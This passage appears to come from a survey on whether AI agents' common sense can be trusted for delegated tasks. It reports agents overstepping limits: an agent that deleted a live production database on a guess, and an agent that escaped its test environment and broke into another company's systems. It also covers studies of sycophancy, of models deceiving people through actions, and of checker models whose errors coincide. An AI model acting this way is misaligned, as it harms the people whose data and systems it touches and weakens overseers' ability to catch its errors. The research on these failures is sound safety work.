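The five agents changed something they should not have in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, a total that includes runs where the agent did nothing. Most used small models, and all ran without the confirmation steps that many companies require, so these are not accident rates for ordinary use. The agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. One model asked in 31.8% of runs in its own company's harness and 10.5% in another, so how often an agent asks depends on the surrounding software as well as the model.

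### Questions that do not look incomplete

Users sometimes leave out information because they don't yet know it matters. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected questions that three junior researchers put to an AI research agent and then rewrote after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. The junior researchers had most often left out the scope, such as a time, place or population (45% of the 176), followed by precise terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

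Wen and colleagues then gave three research agents benchmark questions with such details removed. On one benchmark, removing all three kinds of detail cut the agents' average scores by 60% to 65%. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 18.1% of these cases, and the other two agents in at most 1.2%. The share of cited documents that supported the agents' claims didn't change significantly, so a user could receive a well-supported answer to a different question. For example, one question was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, the answer was mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

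The shortened question about the drug doesn't look incomplete, and a doctor might well have answered it as written. Wen and colleagues scored the answers against the original questions and did not test people on the shortened ones. The drop in scores is therefore a better measure of the effect of missing information than of a lack of common sense in the agents.

### Noticing a gap and asking about it

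Agents also go ahead when the gap in an instruction is obvious. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through and let the agent ask about it. Some agents wrote that the task was missing and then took another action anyway.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured this gap in ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of their questions was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. This looks like the gap between recognising a household danger and acting on it. But many models also called clear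 questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition was only a tendency to label questions that way.

Developers can train agents to ask about vague instructions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked about 85.6% of them and correctly judged whether a question was needed in 84.0% of all cases. But *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that extra questions can waste the user's effort and fill the model's input with irrelevant answers. People also stop reading requests that come too often. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. *LHAW* (2026) concludes that current agents have no robust way to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption.

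### A deleted database

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, made by Cursor and running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. That volume held the live database and the backups stored with it, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

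The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane published this explanation, which is weak evidence of what caused the action because it was written afterwards, but the guess it describes is the kind that Ji and colleagues observed. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* shows the command, which identifies the volume only by a long code. Nothing in the command indicates whether the volume was for testing or live use, so the agent would have had to check.

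Jake Cooper, who heads the database's hosting company, Railway, pointed to other causes. The agent had an access key with full permissions, and it used an old route into the system that lacked the usual delay before a deletion. Railway had separate disaster backups and restored the data within 30 minutes of speaking to Crane, according to both men. Railway then added the delay to the old route.

People make this kind of mistake too. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database after mistaking one server for another. But in the PocketOS case, nobody had asked for anything to be deleted. A colleague with a credentials problem would probably have asked for new credentials, because sending a message is easy and a wrong deletion could have destroyed the company's data.

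### How common common sense is

An agent that filled every gap in an instruction with common sense would still need to know whose common sense to use. Whiting and Watts (2024, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*; abstract reprinted in Lewis 2024, *Who Knows*) measured how much of it people share. They analysed ratings from 2,046 people, each of whom saw 50 of 4,407 statements and answered whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would (CSSLab, *Commonsensicality*). Whiting and Watts concluded that collective common sense is rare, because only a small fraction of people agree on more than a small fraction of the claims.

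That conclusion depends on what the claims were. Some were proverbs and opinions, and nearly half of the respondents disagreed with one of these, "Eighty percent of success is showing up". People agreed more about plainly worded facts, and more about the physical world than about social life. Hosts probably differ much more on whether a helper may read a letter than on whether the glass beside it will break if it falls.

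Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, gave 35 language models the same statements and questions. They scored each person and model by

√(consensus × awareness),

where consensus is the share of statements on which the respondent agrees with the majority, and awareness is the share on which the respondent correctly predicts what the majority thinks. Someone with a consensus of 0.80 and an awareness of 0.70 would score about 0.75.

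Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

A second comparison tested whether models can identify which statements people agree on. Nguyen and colleagues randomly split the human respondents into two halves and found that the halves' scores across statements correlated at 0.60. No model's scores correlated with people's at more than 0.43. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, which would suggest near-unanimous agreement even where people were divided.

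### Different societies

Some differences between people are cultural. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of 10 situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did.

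The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ on the first two. Prompting in local languages helped only a little. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society in the prompt, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they had given for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was the second closest.

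Naming the country may not be enough either. *Common to Whom?* (2026) tested knowledge of everyday customs that differ between regions of India, and models scored between 13.4% and 20.9%.

### Matching the average and misreading the user

In an earlier study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, language models estimated everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most people did. That accuracy does not guarantee that they will understand a particular American user.

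Suppose 80% of hosts want a helper to throw away the newspapers left on a table, and a model knows this figure exactly. If it always throws them away, the other 20%, who want to keep them, will lose their newspapers every time unless the model learns from each host's complaints.

Most users are unusual in some way. If people had ten independent preferences, each with an 80% majority, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of users would be in the majority on all ten. A model that always followed the majority would misread the other 89% at least once. Real preferences are related, so that share would be smaller, but each person would still have some habits that a model could not infer from the average.

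A good helper would ask before acting when a mistake would matter, which requires knowing how much people differ. Suppose a wrong guess about the newspapers is ten times as bad as asking a question. If the guess has an 80% chance of being right, the expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 10 = 2, twice the loss from asking, so the helper should ask. A model that made the same best guess but wrongly put its chance of being right at 98% would calculate an expected loss of only 0.2 and throw the newspapers away without asking.

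## When an alignment scheme can rely on pretrained common sense

A model that overestimates how many hosts throw away their newspapers lacks knowledge that it could get by asking the host. Researchers disagree about how much of the alignment problem consists of such gaps in knowledge, and how much would remain if a model understood every host perfectly.

### Understanding and motivation

Writers on AI risk used to illustrate the alignment problem with stories about servants that take orders literally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined someone wishing for their mother, who is inside a burning building, to be farther from its centre. A genie could grant the wish by throwing her out, but the wisher also wants her alive and unhurt, and a list of everything else the wisher cares about would be extremely long.

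In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models have removed part of this difficulty. A system might understand what people value without ever revealing it. It might also give people a usable judgement by telling them on request whether an outcome is good. And it might care, meaning that it acts to bring about good outcomes. Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected capable systems to understand people. But MIRI's researchers also expected a usable judgement to be hard to obtain, and Barnett says GPT-4 came close to supplying one about as good as an ordinary person's, though he does not claim that GPT-4 cares.

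Yudkowsky replied that the argument had always been about the system's preferences. A very capable system would learn to predict human judgements along with everything else, but it could predict a judgement without acting on it. The length of the wisher's list matters because the system has to try to achieve everything on it. Others added that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones, so training may be no more likely to produce the right one.

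Barnett answers that a system now only has to care about the output of one function, which a short program can call. Critics pointed out that a short program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Defenders consider the comparison unfair because a stranger doesn't know the situation and can't keep up with a fast machine, whereas a language model's knowledge of human values is in the same network that does the planning.

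Results from current models support Barnett's claim that the judgement is available. In LBJ-Bench, the test with the cat and the microwave, 39% of GPT-6 Astra's episodes ended in harm. If a developer had used the model's own answers about risk to block instructions, at most 11% could have. The benchmark doesn't measure how many harmless instructions the same filter would block.

The result also supports Yudkowsky's distinction, since the agent often acted against a judgement it could give. But it is a poor example of not caring, because reminding the agents that the people and animals were alive reduced harm across those tested, and the reminder should have made no difference to an indifferent system. A break-in during 2026 is a better example. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that an agent pursuing a cybersecurity benchmark escaped its test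 environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes this to models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A model capable of the break-in could probably have said, if asked, that its testers would object.

Some researchers doubt that prediction and preference can be separated so cleanly in a language model. If training makes a model reliably more careful, they count that as evidence about what it wants. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the model stays careful in situations unlike its training, and much of the disagreement is about whether it does. A developer deciding whether to delegate a task doesn't have to settle what the model wants, but does need to know whether the model's understanding will control its actions in the cases that matter.

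### Inferring values through the wrong concepts

Some alignment schemes have a system learn people's values from their choices, for example through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain someone's actions. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a system can get the values wrong if it is wrong about the concepts behind the choices.

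Let *R* be the rewards a person cares about, *T* the way actions really change the situation, and *ζ* the observed series of situations *s* and actions *a*. The standard learner calculates

*P*(*R* | *ζ*) ∝ *P*(*R*) ∏ *π*(*a* | *s*; *R*, *T*),

where *π* is the probability that someone who wants *R*, and plans with an accurate picture of the world, would choose that action. As in the naive utility calculus, better actions are more likely but not certain. People often plan with a simpler picture than *T*, however. Rane and colleagues call it a construal, *T̃*, and have the learner infer it along with the rewards:

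*P*(*R*, *T̃* | *ζ*) ∝ *P*(*R*, *T̃*) ∏ *π*(*a* | *s*; *R*, *T̃*).

In their example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise she can walk through it, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the way in will conclude that she prefers fast food.

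Suppose the observer watches her in three neighbourhoods. In the first, an open street leads to the bakery, and she goes there. In the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard, and she gets fast food. Assume that she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and that when she thinks she can reach only one, she goes to that one.

| What Alice prefers | Does she know about the unlocked buildings? | Probability of her three choices |
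|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.950 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.050 |

A standard learner considers only the two rows in which she knows. If it starts with the two equally likely, it now assigns the bakery a probability of 5%. A learner that starts with all four rows equally likely assigns it 91%. More visits to neighbourhoods with courtyards would make the standard learner more confident in the wrong answer.

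Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how far apart the results of the two methods can be on the real task:

*γR*_max *D* / (1 − *γ*)².

Here *R*_max is the largest reward, *D* is the largest difference between an action's real effects and the effects the person expects, and *γ* is the weight on each step relative to the step before. With *γ* = 0.9 the limit is 90 times *R*_max*D*, and with *γ* = 0.99 it is 9,900 times. A small misunderstanding can matter a lot in long plans, although the limit does not describe the typical case.

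To compare the learners with people, Rane and colleagues turned the example into mazes, with pale squares as passages through dark blocks. They showed 100 people the routes of four walkers and asked whether each walker had noticed the passages and which goal the walker preferred. Between 98% and 99% got the preference right in the three easier cases. In the case like Alice's, 70% got it right, but the standard learner was confidently wrong.

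Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.970 with the learner that infers construals and 0.757 with the standard one, but four points are too few to support a strong conclusion. The instructions also told participants that some walkers might overlook the passages, so the experiment shows that people can take another person's construal into account when someone draws attention to it, but not how often they do so unprompted.

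*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that we can assume less about what an AI system means by a word than about what another person means, because people share bodies and experiences as well as a language. Even people with the same value can disagree about how to act on it. Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each, so a child and an adult who both want to share juice fairly could disagree about how to do it.

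In the maze experiments, the researchers gave the learner an exact list of what a walker might overlook. Nobody could write such a list for real life, so a pretrained model would have to suggest the possibilities. But many models predict that Mary will act as if she knew about the mould in the crisps. A learner built on such predictions would conclude, when she bought the crisps, that she doesn't mind mould.

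### What delegation requires

Suppose a model makes a harmful mistake in a fraction *e* of tasks. Somebody or something catches a fraction *c* of these mistakes in time, and each of the others causes a loss *L* that remains after any repair. The expected loss per task is

*e* (1 − *c*) *L*.

Delegation is worthwhile when the expected loss from the model's errors is less than the effort of specifying the matter or checking it. For the error rate *e* to be low, the model's knowledge has to be accurate in the conditions of use and govern what the model does, and both have to remain true after further training and optimisation. For the chance of catching an error, *c*, to be high, errors have to be noticeable. For the loss from an error, *L*, to be low, the harm has to be reversible.

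To test accuracy, developers need cases from the homes or offices where the system will work, including pairs in which one detail reverses the answer, such as whether a container is a tin or a glass jar. A model has to answer about 3,000 independent cases without a mistake before its developer can be 95% confident that it errs less than once in 1,000.

A model may have common-sense knowledge without acting on it. Developers can test whether it does by giving it the actual job, with no hint about what to watch for, and counting what goes wrong. If they can inspect the network, causal interventions can add to this evidence.

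Later training can undo a good safety result, so developers have to repeat safety tests after every update. The robot policy π0.5, for example, caused more harm after extra demonstrations made it more capable. It is harder to test whether a model's judgement stays reliable when another system optimises for its approval. Suppose a planner proposes actions and a model wrongly approves 1% of the bad ones. If the planner tries 100 bad plans and the model's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A realistic test would have a second system search for bad plans that the model approves, instead of drawing bad plans at random.

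Developers can test whether people or programs notice errors by planting known ones and counting how many get flagged. They can test whether damage is reversible by causing it in a copy of the system and trying to repair it, though a burn or a swallowed pill has no comparable repair. At PocketOS, such a rehearsal would have revealed that deleting the live database also deleted the backups stored with it.

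### Errors in answers and errors in action

Developers often estimate *e* by asking a model questions, which is cheap, but the estimate is usually too low. Suppose a developer asks a household model 1,000 times whether it is safe to leave some object within a baby's reach, and the model gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 2%. The robot then tidies a home, where nobody asks. If the model fails to use its knowledge in 30% of the cases where it has it, and always goes wrong where it doesn't, its error rate in action is

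0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.314.

With ten such decisions a day, the developer expects a mistake every five days, but the robot makes about three a day. The 30% figure is plausible, since GPT-5 showed a gap of about that size in SimpleToM. Teaching the model the remaining 2% of the answers would lower its error rate in action only from 31.4% to 30%.

### A second model as a check

Many developers have a second model check the first. If each errs in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both err in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. But models have similar training data, so their errors tend to coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact rate at which two models both accept a false claim:

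*F* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. With error rates of 5% and a correlation of 0.5,

*F* = 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 0.026.

Both models fail on the same decision 2.6% of the time, about ten times as often as they would if their errors were independent. In 10,000 decisions, the first model makes 500 mistakes, and the checker misses about 262 of them instead of 25.

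A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56 on average, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of these shared errors may be correct judgments marked wrong because of mistakes in the benchmark's answers, which would inflate the correlation. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more accurate or capable models make more similar mistakes.

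Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. By a standard approximation, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ* provide as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Hossain and colleagues built ten judges from five small open-weight models. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three stronger judges were equivalent to 1.4.

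Choosing a checker from another model family may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read the judgements of 15 open-weight models and found that errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. The benefit may be larger for more accurate models. The formula implies that these probes accepted roughly a fifth of the false claims, and at that rate many errors coincide by chance. If two models each had an error rate of 5%, the same drop in correlation would reduce joint failures from 2.0% to 1.5%.

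A weaker checker can catch as many errors as a strong one if its mistakes differ from those of the model it checks. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. If a judge errs 8% of the time and is paired with a second judge of the same quality whose errors correlate with its own at 0.56, both are wrong in 4.8% of cases. If it is paired instead with a small model that errs 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, both are wrong in 3.6%. But the small model would also wrongly dispute about 30% of all decisions, compared with about 3% for the stronger checker, and somebody would have to look at each dispute.

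Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as one claim that 61 is less than 72 and another that it is greater. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. Developers can then prove a shared error rate of at least 6%. The method misses the other four shared errors, where at least one model accepts only the false claim. It works least well for models that rarely contradict themselves, because most of their errors are of this kind.

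### When understanding people adds to the risk

A model's understanding of people could meet all five conditions and still lead to harm, because the model can use it for purposes other than helping them. An assistant that realizes a guest doesn't know about the locked door can warn the guest or exploit their ignorance. An assistant that knows what its user hopes to hear can use that knowledge to break bad news gently or to avoid giving it.

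Flattery is the best-documented case. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour. In three experiments with 2,405 people in total, one conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

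Many researchers have blamed models' flattery on training with human ratings, because raters like agreement. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this claim in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) by measuring flattery in three small open models after each stage of training, using three tests. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the tendency was already present after the models had learned to follow instructions. In one test, a user describes their background and views and asks which of two positions the model supports. Even the models that had only been pretrained sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time.

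One plausible explanation is that predicting text rewards a model for working out what a person like the user would say. In this test, the model would be wrongly using its intuitive psychology to predict the user's answer, when the question is what the model itself supports. If so, developers who rely on pretrained common sense also get some flattery with it.

Deception is more demanding. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists three abilities that strategic deception requires: awareness of the situation, pursuit of goals, and a representation of what others believe and how to influence it. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested the last of these by having models create beliefs through actions instead of words. For example, a model could make Liam wrongly believe that a report is in the drawer by letting him see it there,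 sending him out of the room and moving it to the cupboard. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than people.

Every model did better at creating true beliefs than false ones. This is only weak evidence for alignment, though Slater and colleagues consider it a good sign. People showed the same difference, and a false belief is harder to create because the planner has to keep someone from seeing the truth. The gap therefore probably reflects difficulty rather than reluctance to deceive, and it may shrink as models improve.

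However, limiting a model's intuitive psychology would not reliably make it less persuasive. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 and human participants try to persuade a target to choose one of three policies by revealing some facts and withholding others. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 did very well if it could see what the target knew and valued. If it had to find out by asking, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well. Yet o3 persuaded human targets better than people did, most clearly when it could see their views. It apparently relied on rhetoric that works on most people. Evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information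 about its opponent, but also other large studies in which tailored messages did little better than a good general one.

Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, propose making tests of theory of mind part of safety evaluation. A high score would be ambiguous, since a considerate assistant and a manipulative one would both do well. Testing what a model does with its knowledge of the user would be more informative. One test is to change only the user's stated opinion between two conversations and check that the model's answer to a factual question stays the same, since a flatterer's answer would change. Another is to change only what the user knows and check that the explanation changes to fit, which a model with no grasp of its user would fail to do.

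### Alternatives to delegation

Where a model's common sense doesn't meet the conditions, developers can specify in advance what the model should do. A written rule, such as "keep medicine out of the baby's reach", helps most when the danger is known. In AM-Bench, agents almost always followed the rules when their instructions were complete. But to follow the medicine rule, a model still has to recognise medicine in an unmarked bottle and judge how far a baby can reach. In ASIMOV-2.0, models often broke a physical limit that the prompt stated explicitly. A conventional program can enforce a rule more strictly, but only if the rule depends on something the program can measure.

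Physical limits don't depend on the model's understanding. If a robot's arm can push only weakly, it will do less harm when it closes a microwave door on a cat the model failed to notice. The equivalent in software is an access key that can't delete anything. These limits also rule out some useful work, since a weak arm can't lift a full pan. They offer no protection when a harmful action takes little force, such as putting a bottle of pills beside the bread.

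Asking a person to confirm each action adds human common sense, but people approve most requests and often know only what the agent tells them. An agent that wrongly believes a storage volume is for testing will ask, "May I delete the test volume?", and its user will probably say yes. The user then repeats the agent's mistake, so their errors correlate, as those of two models do. A better request would show facts that don't depend on the agent's belief, such as which systems used the volume in the past hour.

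In a layered design, a robot has several safeguards, and an accident happens only if all of them fail. The formula for shared errors applies here too. Suppose the model misses 5% of impending collisions, and a contact sensor in the arm misses 10%. The sensor's failures have little to do with the model's, so both miss about 0.5% of collisions. If the backup were instead a second model that also misses 5%, and the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss 2.6%. The sensor is therefore about five times as effective a backup as the second model, although it misses twice as many collisions on its own. But the sensor can't detect what is in a bottle, so it can't prevent poisoning.
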